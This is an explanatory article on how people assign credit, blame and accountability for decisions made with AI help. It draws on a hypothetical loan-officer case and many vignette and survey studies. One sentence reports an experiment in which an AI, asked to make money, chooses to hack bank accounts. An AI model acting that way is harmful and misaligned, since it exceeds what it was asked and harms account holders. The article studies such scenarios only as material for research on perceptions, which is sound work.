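# Ownership drift in AI-assisted decisions: who gets the credit and who answers for the harm

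## What does it mean to own a decision made with AI?

Ownership drift is the gradual loss of a clear human owner for decisions that people make with the help of AI. It shows in who gets the credit when a decision turns out well and who answers for it when it does harm. The worry arises wherever software recommends a decision and a person approves it, as now happens in lending, hiring and insurance. People mean at least six different things by "owning" a decision, and the evidence on whether drift happens is hard to interpret without distinguishing them.

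Ruth is a hypothetical loan officer whose bank licenses a scoring model from a software vendor. For every application, her screen shows a score, a recommendation to approve or decline, and a one-line explanation. The bank's head of lending chose the model and set the cut-off score. Ruth can overrule a recommendation, but each override needs a written reason and a supervisor's signature, and she has forty applications a day to review.

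In March a baker with patchy accounts asks for a loan to open a second shop. On her own, Ruth would have hesitated, but the model recommends approval, so she approves, and the baker repays early. In April a nurse applies for a mortgage. The model counts her parental leave as a break in employment and recommends declining. Ruth has the payslips in front of her and wonders about them, but she declines anyway. The nurse, who met all the bank's lending rules, loses the flat and complains.

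Writers on this subject often use cases like Ruth's. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) opens with a lending team that has turned away qualified applicants. The loan officer insists that she followed the workflow, the vendor argues that the model only recommended, and the compliance unit cannot find a single act that caused the harm. In The Decision Lab's *Why do AI systems make responsibility feel like no one’s job?*, a bank points out that humans made the final decisions, while its staff say they followed the system. Everyone in these stories could be telling the truth, because they are talking about different things.

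### Six things that "owning" can mean

Causing an outcome is the broadest of them. The nurse's refusal had many causes, including the engineers' treatment of leave, the head of lending's cut-off, Ruth's click and the software. Something can be a cause without having a mind or duties, so identifying the causes doesn't settle who deserves credit or blame.

Credit and blame are the praise or fault that people assign for an outcome, and they don't always match how much someone caused it. Ruth's click contributed as much to the baker's good outcome as to the nurse's bad one. A colleague might still think that she earned little praise for agreeing with a recommendation she would not have reached alone, and plenty of blame for ignoring the payslips. The credit or blame people assign can also differ from what someone deserves, so a survey can measure how many people blame Ruth but not whether they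 are right.

Answerability is the duty to explain and defend a decision and to bear its consequences. Much of the literature calls this accountability. The Decision Lab, drawing on philosophical work, distinguishes it from responsibility in the narrower sense of having a role or an obligation. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (Ye, 2026), a position paper on human–AI collaboration, sets a demanding standard, under which the owner of a judgment can explain the reasoning, endorse the outcome, respond to a challenge and take responsibility for correction. Ruth doesn't meet the first condition if she can tell the nurse only that the score was low.

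Ye uses the term "unowned judgment" for an AI-shaped judgment that enters consequential work with nobody able to stand behind it. One example is a peer reviewer who submits a model's objections to a scientific paper but could not defend them if the author replied. Ye calls this responsibility without ownership, because the reviewer remains formally responsible. A person can also have ownership without credit. A journalist, for example, may understand and stand behind every line of an article but still lose credit once colleagues learn that AI helped.

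Owning a decision also involves decision authority, the real power to accept, change, refuse or stop it. Ruth has this power on paper, but the queue and the override form limit it in practice. In a newspaper opinion piece, *AI can make work faster while accountability gets slower*, Smit (2026) points out that in ordinary business the person doing a task often lacks the authority to make the decision. A service agent, for example, may own a customer's case but have no right to grant a refund. Software can move the case along in seconds, but the case then waits until someone with the right to decide picks it up.

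Liability is a legal duty to pay for or repair harm. The bank may have to compensate the nurse whatever anyone thinks of Ruth. Criminal guilt is separate and can fall on a different party. RAND's *Your New Teammate Is a Machine. Are You Ready?* (2025) describes a fatal 2018 accident in which an Uber self-driving car failed to identify a person with a bicycle and did not brake. Five years later, the person behind the wheel pleaded guilty to endangerment.

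Psychological ownership, finally, is a person's feeling that a piece of work or a decision is theirs. In *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks*, Wei, Subbiah and colleagues (2026) asked people to describe one recent task done with AI that felt like their own and one that did not. One respondent wrote of the second task, "I reviewed, I looked, I was in the loop, but I wasn't in charge." Ruth could say the same on most afternoons. The feeling does not depend only on how much of the work a person did. Only 42% of respondents were sure they could have done the task that felt like their own without AI, against 63% for the task that did not. Some of the proudest respondents were writers who could not draw and had used AI to illustrate their books. The survey is small (52 complete responses) and leans heavily towards keen AI users from the researchers' own networks, so it is better evidence of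 what the feeling is like than of how common it is.

In the nurse's case, these six can easily fall to different parties. The vendor's engineers made the original mistake. The nurse blames Ruth, the head of lending had the authority to change the cut-off, and the bank pays. Nobody at the bank can explain how the model treats parental leave, and Ruth does not feel that she decided anything. If the blame stays with her even though she had little control, she is in what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a moral crumple zone. If no person could fairly bear the blame, philosophers call this a responsibility gap.

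### The IBM line

The best-known argument that whoever makes a decision must be able to answer for it comes from a page supposedly used in a 1979 IBM training course, though the evidence for that origin is weak. According to the page, "a computer can never be held accountable" and must therefore never make a management decision.

Willison (2025), in *A computer can never be held accountable*, believes that the image first appeared online in a tweet of February 2017. The person who posted it said that it came from internal training in 1979, and later wrote that a flood in 2019 had destroyed the original. Jonty Wareing asked IBM's corporate archives about the source, and an archivist searched several times and found nothing. This is weak evidence against the image, since branch offices apparently often produced material that nobody archived. *AI decision-making* (Bonderud, 2025), on IBM's own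 website, credits the line to an "IBM Training Manual, 1979" but points to no document. The line may well be genuine, but the only public evidence is one image and the word of the person who posted it.

The argument also skips a step. A computer cannot answer for a decision, but a bank could let the model decide and name a person to answer for every refusal. Ruth's bank already follows the rule as written, since a human clicks every time, but the nurse is no better off.

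### Ownership drift as two claims

The idea of drift adds a direction to all this. It makes two claims, and either could be true without the other.

The credit claim is that credit for a success moves from the person to the system. When the baker repays early, the head of lending praises the new model at the quarterly meeting, and nobody mentions Ruth.

The answerability claim is that after a failure, no person clearly answers. The nurse gets three polite letters and no explanation.

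The credit claim and the answerability claim need different tests. To test the credit claim, researchers can compare how much people praise someone who decided with AI and someone who decided alone. Measuring blame cannot test the answerability claim in the same way, because people may blame Ruth heavily even when nobody has both the knowledge to explain the refusal and the power to reverse it. A study in which observers blame the human is therefore good evidence against the idea that blame shifts to the AI, but much weaker evidence that anyone answers for the decision. "Drift" also implies change over time. A one-off experiment can find a difference between deciding with AI and deciding without it, but it cannot show ownership declining over months.

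Ownership drift is an idea from recent management writing, not an established scientific construct with an agreed definition and a tested scale. LSI's *How AI adoption changes accountability across the organisation* (2025), from a London business school that sells courses on AI leadership, warns that decision ownership "can drift without notice". In its example, a recruitment team starts using a model to rank candidates for convenience, and hiring managers eventually stop challenging the ranking. The newsletter Level Up Mindset also warns that perceived ownership of outcomes can drift, making it easy to blame the model, the data or the process after a bad result. Neither presents a study of its own showing that this happens. *Ownership Drift* is also the title of an entry in The Hard Parts, a catalogue of common failures in software engineering, where it means that responsibility for a system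 grows unclear as teams and structures change, with or without AI.

These writers mostly care about failure and say little about the credit claim. The Decision Lab argues nearly the opposite of that claim, that everyone can take some of the credit when a decision goes well.

### Who is judging

Much of the apparent disagreement in this field comes from asking different people. Outside observers, such as the nurse, a newspaper reader or a juror, know the outcome and roughly how it came about. They can assign credit and blame, but they often know nothing about the queue or the override form.

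The user knows what she did, has something to lose, and is the only person who can report how the decision felt. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* describes growing evidence that AI lessens users' sense of responsibility for the consequences of such decisions. In an experiment reported in *Delegated Minds* (Rose, Coors and Weinmann, 2026), 138 people completed a writing task either by hand or with a GPT-based assistant. Those with the assistant felt less ownership of the result, which statistically accounted for their lower sense of responsibility. Observers can still hold the same people more responsible. Ruth, for example, can feel less like the author of the refusal while the nurse holds her more responsible for it.

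Organisations are in a different position because they assign authority and can say in advance who will answer for a decision, but many have not done so. Entrepreneur's *Who's at Fault When AI Makes a Serious Mistake?* reports a Wharton School survey of more than 1,000 business leaders. Roughly a quarter said the worker who used the tool should answer for a consequential AI error, and similar shares chose the worker's boss and the firm's risk team. About one in ten held the vendor responsible, and a similar share did not know.

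Donna Wilczek, an executive at the software company Basware, says in ITPro's *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist?* that accountability should follow ownership of the process. Whoever approves an AI agent's role is accountable for that design, while an employee who reviews a single case is accountable only for the decision they are actually able to make. By that rule, the head of lending is accountable for deploying the model with no check on how it treats leave, and Ruth is accountable for the payslips only to the extent that she could read them while handling forty files a day.

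The organisation's view also has blind spots. The consultant Guy Pearce, whom Bonderud interviewed, considers AI lending decisions relatively low-stakes because he takes the worst case to be a borrower who defaults. This leaves out the applicant who is wrongly refused.

### How a vignette experiment works

Much of the evidence about observers, and some of the evidence about users, comes from vignette experiments, in which participants read a short invented case and judge the parties in it. In one such study, Nyilasy and colleagues asked 302 people from an online panel to imagine working in a two-member team that processed loan applications. The researchers randomly assigned participants to read that their teammate was either a human colleague or an AI system. Everyone then read that customers had complained of discriminatory lending and that an internal audit had found the team responsible.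 Nothing in the story showed which member had made the mistake. Participants used a 0-to-100 slider to divide the responsibility between themselves and the teammate.

The team assigned people to the two groups at random, so a difference between the group averages that is too large to be luck must come from the one detail that varied. The same method works for other details. In a later study, the team replaced "you" with a stranger called Jo for half the participants, which separates how people judge themselves from how they judge others.

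Participants gave themselves an average of 47.81 points on the slider when the teammate was an AI and 40.81 when it was a human. The AI teammate raised their own share by seven points, but that share was still slightly under half, so the result does not show that people blame themselves instead of the AI.

A larger worry is that such answers may not show how people would act, since participants have no job to lose and no angry customer on the phone. Nyilasy and colleagues acknowledge that they measured stated responsibility, not actions such as reporting an error, apologising or accepting a sanction. They also acknowledge that all their scenarios came from bank lending.

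Studies comparing vignette answers with real behaviour have had mixed results. For *Factorial Survey Experiments to Predict Real-World Behavior*, Forster and Neugebauer (2024) sent 3,002 fictitious applications to real apprenticeship vacancies in Germany and recorded which ones drew an invitation. Eight weeks later they showed nearly identical applicants to the same employers in a survey, which 480 completed. The survey results did not correspond well with what employers had done, and filtering out respondents who were careless or eager to look good did not fix this. In *Validating a willingness to share measure of a vignette experiment* (2025), respondents said whether they would donate their social media data to research and received a real invitation to do so nine months later. The correlation between what they said and what they did was 0.28.

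*Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior* (Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto, 2015) compared survey answers about which hypothetical immigrants should get citizenship with the outcomes of real naturalisation decisions. Forster and Neugebauer list it among the studies that found better agreement, at least on the relative weight of different factors.

None of these checks concerned blame. The problem is smaller there than it looks, because researchers first developed vignettes to measure attitudes and moral judgements, and an observer's blame is a judgement. A vignette can give a fair idea of how a stranger would judge Ruth after reading the nurse's story in a newspaper, but it is a much poorer guide to whether Ruth would ring the nurse, own up to her supervisor or overrule the next recommendation.

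## Does AI get more credit for good outcomes than blame for bad ones?

When the baker repaid early, the head of lending praised the model. If people credit AI for good results but don't blame it for bad ones, he should be slower to fault the model in the nurse's case. In the best-known experiment on this question, people held an AI driving assistant far more responsible for avoiding a crash than for having one, but the assistant had done its job correctly both times. Other studies suggest that people do hold an AI responsible when it gives bad advice or chooses a harmful method.

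### The driving experiment

Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023), in *Intelligence brings responsibility*, gave 746 people from an online panel one short story each about a driver called Alex. Alex reaches a foggy junction where another car has priority. His new car has an AI assistant that warns of danger, either by speaking or by vibrating the steering wheel. In some versions the assistant works, and in others a wiring fault has disabled it and Alex knows this. He brakes in every version, and either stops in time or hits the other car.

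Participants then used a slider from −100 (completely disagree) to 100 (completely agree) to rate how much they agreed that Alex was responsible for the accident, or for avoiding it. They rated the assistant's responsibility the same way.

A working assistant's average responsibility rating was 86 points higher when Alex avoided the crash than when he crashed, while Alex's own rating differed by only 3 points. The differences that Longin and colleagues report imply that people, on average, agreed that the assistant was responsible for avoiding the crash (a rating above zero) and disagreed that it was responsible for the crash (a rating below zero). Ratings of praise and blame followed the same pattern. It made no difference whether the assistant spoke or vibrated.

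Comparing Alex with an Alex whose assistant was broken shows a larger effect than his 3 points. A working assistant lowered his responsibility for the crash by 28 points and for avoiding it by 43. He may therefore have lost more credit than blame, though the margins of error around the two figures overlap slightly.

The same comparison bears on the idea that credit *moves* from the person to the system. When Alex avoided the crash, switching the assistant on lowered his credit by 43 points and raised the AI's by 137. The AI gained so much partly because the broken assistant started near the bottom of the scale, but most of its credit still did not come at Alex's expense. Separate sliders for Alex and the AI made this result possible. Nyilasy and colleagues' lending study used a single slider, so every point one side gained had to come from the other.

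*AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, a 2026 vignette study of a legal decision, supports the same conclusion. As the AI's part in the decision grew from low to high, the human's perceived responsibility fell from 5.56 to 3.87 on a seven-point scale. The AI's rose by more, from 1.99 to 4.76.

### A correct warning both times

Longin's (2023) doctoral thesis, *The Social Role of AI Advisers*, contains the full wording of the driving stories. In both versions, the working assistant warns Alex of the danger ahead and he brakes as advised. He avoids a crash as a result in one version and crashes anyway in the other, though the AI makes no mistake. Participants could suppose that he had been driving too fast for the fog or had braked too late, but nothing in the story confirms or rules out either.

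The asymmetry therefore seems fairly reasonable, because the warning helped prevent one crash and did nothing to cause the other. Someone can credit a smoke alarm with saving a family without blaming it when it rings and the family still can't get out. The equivalent at Ruth's bank would be a model that soundly recommends a loan to a baker whose shop then floods. We can infer much less from the experiment about the nurse, because the model got her case wrong.

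Longin and colleagues also tested the two outcomes in separate stages. In the first, 388 people read about a crash, and in the second, a new group of 358 read about an escape. Within each stage, people were randomly assigned to a working or a broken assistant, but they were not randomly assigned to an outcome. The groups were alike in age, education and familiarity with AI, and any remaining differences are unlikely to explain a gap of 86 points. But the question also changed with the outcome. "Responsible for the accident" sounds like an accusation, while "responsible for avoiding an accident" sounds closer to thanks, and people may agree with the second more readily. Even when the assistant was broken, people rated Alex's own responsibility 18 points higher for avoiding a crash than for having one.

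To test whether these results were specific to AI, Longin and colleagues gave 194 more people a version with a non-AI tool in place of the assistant. The tool gained no responsibility when it was working, and Alex's rating fell by 17 points, which was not statistically significant in their model. They concluded that people share responsibility between a driver and a machine only when the machine is AI. The tool was a set of fog lights, according to *Held responsible, yet mere tools*, Dolan's (2023) report for the science news site PsyPost. Fog lights help a driver see but don't warn him to brake, so the difference might come from the warning and have little to do with AI.

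The follow-up also included only the crash, so it cannot show whether an ordinary warning buzzer would have earned as much credit for an escape as the AI did. That comparison is the most important one for a claim about AI and credit.

There is some reason to think it would. Longin and colleagues cite earlier research on human advisers, which found that people see an adviser as more in control, and so more responsible, when things go well than when they go badly. If so, the driving result reflects how people treat advisers in general. Another possibility is that blame requires some sort of intention, while praise requires less or none. Participants called the assistant a tool throughout, even while holding it responsible for the escape. Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, found that people blame an AI more for wrongdoing when they see a human-like mind in it, so they may not blame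 one they see as a mere tool.

### When the AI does something wrong

Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, studied the case of an AI that acts alone and does something harmful. In their story, Jarvis manages a farming company's potato fields and spreads a fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Each of the 513 participants read that Jarvis was an employee, a subcontracting firm or a robot able to make its own decisions. The versions also differed in whether Jarvis knew about the pollution and in the weather that followed. In a dry season many people fell seriously ill, while in a rainy one the fertiliser washed out and nobody did.

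People tend to blame a human more when a risky act happens to end in harm. Participants instead blamed the robot less when people fell ill than when nobody did, which Stuart and Kneer call the inverse outcome effect. The evidence for this effect is weak. The difference was barely statistically significant when the robot knew about the pollution (p = 0.047, against a threshold of 0.05) and not significant when it didn't know (p = 0.078). There is stronger evidence that, when harm occurred, participants blamed the robot less than they blamed the employee or the firm.

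Stuart and Kneer's preferred explanation is that serious harm makes people look for a responsible human, so they are reluctant to blame the robot. They also suggest that people use blame to teach a lesson or make an example of someone, and that neither works well on a robot. If they are right, low blame for a machine is a sign that observers want a person to answer for the harm, and it doesn't mean that everyone escapes blame. But participants rated only Jarvis, so the experiment cannot show whether they blamed a human instead. They also did not rate praise, so the study supports only the part about blame in the claim that AI gets more credit than blame.

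*Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2021) reports two experiments on blame and praise for bail decisions. Both used real defendants from a Florida county and their scores from COMPAS, a program that assesses the risk of reoffending. In the first experiment, an AI or a human adviser recommended granting or refusing bail, and a judge always followed the advice. In the second, an AI or a human judge made the decision. About 200 people took part in each. They learned whether the defendant had gone on to reoffend, and rated how much blame or praise the adviser or judge deserved.

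Participants blamed AI and human advisers to a similar degree, and praised them to a similar degree. They also blamed AI and human judges similarly, but praised the human judges more, by 0.46 of a point on a seven-point scale. This doesn't fit well with the idea that people are especially generous to AI when things go well. For both humans and AI, blame was also among the lowest ratings, while praise was near the middle of the scale. People may be more willing to give praise than blame for bail decisions, whether a human or an AI makes them.

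Unlike the driving study, the bail study directly compares an AI with a human in the same job. With samples of this size, it could have missed a small difference, and its participants were younger and more liberal than the American public. In the first experiment, participants rated only the adviser, not the judge who took the advice, so the results don't show what happens to the credit of someone in Ruth's position.

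*Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) looked at people who followed advice to act selfishly or generously. Participants shifted almost the same amount of responsibility to an AI adviser for selfish behaviour (an average score of 35.74) as for generous behaviour (34.95). They shifted slightly more to human advisers (37.79 and 37.50). There was no gap like the one in the driving study. One of several differences between the experiments is that advice to be selfish is itself bad, while Alex's assistant gave the same good advice before the escape and before the crash.

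An AI can attract more blame than the person using it. In one experiment in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), a user asked an AI to make money and it chose to hack bank accounts. On average, participants rated the AI's blame at 78.4 and the user's at 45.

### Why a user might lose credit and keep the blame

Users of generative AI (software that produces text or images on request) may face an asymmetry too. Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues (2023) argue in *Generative AI Entails a Credit-Blame Asymmetry* that these users deserve less credit for good results but can still deserve full blame for bad ones.

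Their argument starts from the idea that credit requires more than blame does. A person can deserve blame for a bad result they didn't intend, because recklessness or negligence is enough, as it is under many legal standards. To deserve credit, a person has to make an effort, show some talent or sacrifice something.

Using generative AI makes it harder to earn credit for a good text, but no harder to be blamed for a bad one. A user can produce a useful text with AI without meeting the conditions for credit. If the same user publishes a harmful text without reading it properly, they are still to blame, because carelessness is enough for blame.

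This argument is about what people deserve, and it applies only to the extent that the user contributed little. Someone who rejects dozens of drafts, rewrites the best one and checks every fact has shown effort and judgement, and the argument gives no reason to deny them credit. The problem also predates AI. A person who forwards a friend's article earns little praise if it is good and may deserve blame if it is libellous. AI makes that position much more common, and Porsdam Mann and colleagues expect it to create "achievement gaps", in which work produces good results that no human can claim as an achievement.

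The argument about blame is less secure than it looks, because the same standard can lead to different amounts of blame. Negligence means taking less care than someone reasonably could have. A user who misses a model's mistake may deserve less blame than someone who made the same mistake unaided if the model's mistakes are very hard to spot. But if everyone knows that the model makes mistakes, reasonable care may include more checking, and a user who skips it may deserve more blame.

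### Robin's blog post in four countries

*Credit and blame for AI–generated content* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary people judge users in this way. Its 1,802 participants, in the United Kingdom, the United States, China and Singapore, read about Robin, who publishes a blog post after skimming it. Robin had produced the post with a standard language model such as ChatGPT, with a personalised model trained further on Robin's past writing, or by hand using information from the internet. The post was full of either useful information or harmful disinformation. Participants rated how much credit or blame Robin deserved on a scale from 0 to 100.

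In every country and every version, participants gave Robin more blame for the harmful post than credit for the useful one. This gap resembles the predicted asymmetry but is not specific to AI use, since it also appeared when Robin wrote the post without AI. Earp and colleagues add that people may use credit and blame scales differently, so the two sets of ratings may not be comparable.

Comparing Robin's ratings with and without AI avoids both problems. The table uses figures from Earp and colleagues to show how much each kind of model changed Robin's average rating relative to writing by hand. Asterisks mark statistically significant differences.

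| Country | Credit, standard model | Credit, personalised model | Blame, standard model | Blame, personalised model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | −18.5* | −4.2 | +11.4* | +13.2* |
| United States | −24.7* | −7.2 | +5.5 | +2.7 |
| China | −11.8* | −6.7 | −3.1 | +2.2 |

Participants in all three countries gave Robin less credit for a useful post written with a standard model, and neither kind of model significantly reduced the blame for a harmful one. The credit–blame asymmetry predicts this pattern, but British participants went beyond it by blaming Robin more for a harmful post written with a standard model. Earp and colleagues had not expected this and could not explain it from their data.

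Singapore is missing from the table because of a programming error. Participants there who were supposed to read about Robin writing without AI saw an explanation of language models before giving their ratings, so the researchers dropped them. The remaining Singaporean participants gave Robin 17.6 points more credit for using the personalised model than the standard one, much like participants in the United States (17.6) and the United Kingdom (14.3). In China the difference was only 5.1 points and not significant. Chinese participants also blamed Robin 5.3 points more for using the personalised model, but that result faded once the researchers adjusted for people's experience with AI and attitudes to technology.

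Personalisation changes how much of Robin's earlier work lies behind the post, but not how much work Robin does on the day. Outside China, personalisation restored most of the lost credit. Some participants said they gave low ratings for the standard model because Robin had made little effort, and others mentioned a lack of creativity. Earp and colleagues did not formally analyse these comments, and their design cannot separate the two reasons.

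Robin was careless in every version of the story. One American participant wrote, "If you publish it under your name, it's your responsibility," which is an understandable reaction to someone who had barely read the post. The experiment doesn't show how people would judge a careful user who missed a well-hidden mistake. The researchers also excluded more than a quarter of their British and American participants, mostly for failing a question that checked whether they had understood the introduction. Participants answered in the summer of 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT's release, and attitudes may have shifted since.

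### Two different asymmetries

Alex's case and Robin's involve different comparisons, so "AI gets the credit and humans get the blame" doesn't accurately sum up both. Longin and colleagues found that people rated the AI differently after a good outcome than after a bad one. Earp and colleagues compared ratings of a person who had used AI with ratings of the same person working without it. They didn't ask how much credit the AI deserved, so Robin's lost credit may have gone to the AI, to the people whose writing had trained it, or to nobody.

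Either asymmetry could exist without the other. The head of lending might give the model as much credit for the baker's loan as blame for the nurse's refusal, but give Ruth little credit for the loan and full blame for the refusal. That would be the human asymmetry alone. This pattern resembles the AI penalty, the lower pay or credit that people give to a worker known to have used AI.

The two experiments found different effects on the user's blame. A working assistant reduced Alex's responsibility for the crash by 28 points, whereas AI did not significantly reduce Robin's blame and increased it in Britain. Carelessness could explain the difference, since Alex heeded a sound warning and braked while Robin skimmed a post and published it. But the cases differ in other ways too. For example, Alex's assistant only advised him, while Robin's model wrote the text. Neither study varied how careful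 the user was, so a better test would vary only how well the user checked, with the same AI and outcome. Ruth's treatment of the nurse is closer to Robin's behaviour than to Alex's, because she had the evidence in front of her and still followed the model.

Participants gave the AI assistant a good deal of credit and held the driver, Alex, less responsible when it was working. But the reported differences imply that, on average, they still agreed he was responsible for the crash in that case.

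They were also judging strangers, and people may do the opposite when judging their own work. In *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*, students with open access to ChatGPT tended to claim the credit for correct answers and blame the AI for wrong ones.

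## What happens to a worker's credit when AI use is known?

Workers usually lose credit when other people learn that they used AI, even if the work is just as good. Researchers have found this AI penalty in pay, in ratings of competence and in trust. It shrinks when the worker clearly did the most important part of the job, or when the employer has encouraged people to use AI. Most of the evidence concerns people who make something with AI, such as an advert or code. Ruth approves or rejects a model's recommendations, so the results may not fully apply to her.

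### Lower pay for the same job

In *The AI Penalty* (2026), Kim, Schweitzer and colleagues report 13 studies with 4,956 participants, who consistently gave lower pay to workers who had used AI. The penalty appeared for full-time, part-time and freelance workers, and in both required payments and optional bonuses. An earlier version, *The AI Penalization Effect* (2025), covers 11 studies.

In the first nine of those studies the pay was hypothetical, so a low offer hurt nobody. But the penalty also appeared in the other two, in which participants set real pay for gig workers. People therefore impose the penalty even when it lowers someone's actual pay.

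Participants paid AI users less even when Kim and colleagues controlled for the quality of the work, by holding it constant in some studies and adjusting for it statistically in others. The researchers used these controls because people might simply assume that AI makes the work worse.

Lower pay can be fair if a client is paying for a designer's time and the job took an hour instead of a day. That reason doesn't apply if the client is paying for the finished design, which is the same either way.

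### Effort and agency

In the 2025 version, Kim and colleagues traced the penalty to a belief that AI users deserve less credit. In 2026 they explained the lower pay by perceived effort and perceived agency. Agency here means how much of the main intellectual or creative contribution comes from the worker. A designer who works out a concept and has AI produce ten variations has a lot of agency, while someone who asks AI for logos and picks the nicest one has little, even if choosing takes an afternoon.

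Workers who kept creative agency over the core of a task recovered most of the lost pay. This fits the earlier finding that, outside China, a personalised model restored most of Robin's lost credit.

Employment contracts that prohibited pay cuts also reduced the penalty. Freelancers and other workers without such contracts are therefore more exposed to it. A contract may protect Ruth's salary, but her supervisor could still think less of her when deciding on promotions.

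Agency also helps explain why Ruth earns so little praise for the baker's loan, since the recommendation came from the model. She would show the most agency by overruling the model, but the bank makes that the hardest option.

In The Next Web's *Bosses want you to use AI. Then they credit the AI*, Christoph Riedl, one of Kim's co-authors, says that when a worker discloses AI use without details, managers seem to assume the worker used it in a way that reduces agency. He advises workers to keep control of the core task and explain exactly what the AI did.

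### Judgments of competence and motivation

Jessica Reif, Richard Larrick and Jack Soll ran four experiments with more than 4,400 participants on how people judge colleagues who use AI. *People who use AI may pay a social price* (Dolan, 2025) describes one in which 1,215 participants read about employees who had help from AI, help from a coworker or no help. Participants rated the AI users as lazier and less competent, diligent and independent than the other two groups. The employee's age, gender and occupation did not affect the ratings.

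Reif and her colleagues also tested hiring by asking 1,718 people to act as managers and choose between candidates who used AI daily and candidates who never did. The managers' pay depended on how well their chosen candidate performed, so they had a reason to choose carefully. Managers who did not use AI tended to prefer candidates who didn't either, while managers who used it frequently were more likely to prefer daily users.

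The penalty also depended on the type of task. In an experiment with 1,006 participants, it disappeared for a digital task that suited AI, such as writing personalised emails, and participants rated AI users as slightly better suited to that task. Non-users were harsher about AI users applying for manual tasks, such as taking notes by hand. These results suggest that people partly judge whether AI is a sensible tool for the job.

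The participants had only read about the AI users they judged. Reif notes that the effect may be weaker when a manager already knows someone as a hard worker.

Engineers judge one another in a similar way. In *Research: The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (2025), 1,026 engineers reviewed the same Python code. They rated its author's competence 9% lower on average if they believed the author had used AI. The penalty was larger for women and older workers, unlike in Reif's experiments.

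Using AI can hurt a worker's reputation even when it doesn't change how people judge the work. Across three experiments and a field survey, *Creative Collaboration With Artificial Intelligence Negatively Impacts Creator Reputation*, by McGuire and colleagues, found that people judged creators who had worked with AI more harshly than those who had worked with another person, but found no reliable difference in how people judged the creative work.

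### Loss of trust after disclosure

*Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) summarises 13 experiments on trust by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann, with more than 5,000 participants. They define trust as a willingness to make oneself vulnerable to another person's actions. Students' trust in a professor fell by 16% when they learned that the professor had used AI for grading. Clients' trust in graphic designers fell by 20% after a similar disclosure, and investors' trust in firms that disclosed AI use in their adverts fell by 18%. A manager who no longer trusts Ruth is unlikely to praise her judgement, though losing trust isn't the same as losing credit.

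In *The transparency dilemma*, Schilke and Reimann report experiments in which disclosing AI use reduced trust, even when people said that they had used AI only for proofreading or that a human had reviewed the output. Trust fell whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory.

This complicates Riedl's advice to explain exactly what the AI did. The two sets of studies measured different things, and a worker might recover most of the pay without recovering the trust. People may also doubt a worker who says that AI only did the proofreading. Explaining the details is probably still better than only saying that AI helped, but it may not restore full credit.

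To find out why trust falls, Schilke and Reimann, in *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?*, asked 130 people to imagine that an acquaintance in human resources had started using ChatGPT to screen and shortlist job applicants. The 76 who found this socially inappropriate said that it wasn't common practice, that the acquaintance was taking the easy route, or that relying on AI for such a human process seemed insincere. A later vignette experiment supported the explanation that AI use seems unusual, which makes the person using it seem less committed and less authentic, and therefore less trustworthy.

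Some of these objections are reasonable. A job applicant has an interest in whether anyone read the application, just as the nurse has an interest in whether Ruth read the payslips. When AI replaces judgement that other people were relying on, it may be sensible for them to lose trust.

Managers may also trust AI users less about things other than the quality of their work. HealthDay's *Using AI At Work Might Undermine The Boss' Trust In You* (2026) describes a study in which Samuel Meyers, Yochanan Bigman and Roman Briker had participants supervise people who wrote social media posts. The supervisors could accept a worker's account of the hours spent on the posts or ask for verification. Workers who wrote the posts themselves had a 68% chance of being trusted, compared with 24% for those who used AI. Hours are an especially sensitive subject because someone who finishes quickly with AI has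 an obvious reason to exaggerate them.

The penalty shrank considerably when the organisation explicitly encouraged AI use. HealthDay reports that some penalty remained, while People Matters' *Employees who use ChatGPT may be trusted less by managers* reports that it was no longer statistically significant. Both can be true, since a small remaining gap may be hard to distinguish from chance. Having no policy led to about the same loss of trust as banning AI.

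The evidence is mixed on whether the penalty fades as people get used to AI. Reif found that frequent AI users were less likely to see other users as lazy. But Schilke and Reimann found a loss of trust even among people who used AI often, and Meyers and his colleagues found that supervisors' own experience with AI did not consistently reduce the penalty. In *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care*, 1,030 participants judged adverts for fictitious family doctors. They rated doctors who said they used AI as less warm and less competent, and younger participants reacted more strongly.

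### Where the lost credit goes

A client who pays a designer less for using AI doesn't necessarily give the AI the credit the designer loses. The AI penalty alone therefore doesn't show that credit moves from people to systems.

A survey at IBM suggests that people who write with AI are reluctant to give it much credit. In *Which Contributions Deserve Credit?*, He, Houde and Weisz (2025) asked 155 IBM employees to imagine writing a text at work with either a colleague or an AI system, with about half assigned to each. Participants then assigned authorship for various contributions on a scale from −3 (you are the sole author) through 0 (equal authorship) to 3 (your partner is the sole author).

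When a partner wrote about half the text, respondents gave a human partner an average score of −0.16, close to equal authorship. They gave an AI partner −0.67, which He and colleagues class as secondary authorship. They gave AI less credit even for writing the entire text, scoring it 2.05, compared with 2.70 for a colleague. AI received less credit for nearly every kind of contribution, though several differences were not statistically significant, including those for combining notes into a coherent text and making recommendations.

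The scale divides authorship between the user and the AI, so respondents who give the AI less keep more for themselves. They were also judging their own imagined work, which gave them a reason to be generous to themselves. The pay studies asked outsiders to judge somebody else. Both findings are possible even if nobody admires the AI. Together, they suggest that users think most of the credit is still theirs, while observers think users have earned less of it.

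Some managers, however, seem to credit the AI. Entrepreneur's *Did AI Help With the Work?* retells the story of Aubrey, a healthcare analyst in New York who spent more than a year on a project and used the chatbot Claude for a small part of it. Her manager wanted her to give Claude a larger role in a presentation to senior leaders. Aubrey mentioned Claude but made clear that she had done most of the work. The manager interrupted to say that Aubrey had built the project in a minute with AI, and later told her that the presentation had counted against her in her annual review.

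Deepak, an IT developer, told his managers he was using AI coding agents for routine work. They began to attribute all his good work to the agents, and he believes this delayed his promotion. The Next Web quotes him: "The praise goes to AI, but going through its content is our responsibility." His complaint resembles the credit–blame asymmetry, except that the AI gets the praise the user loses.

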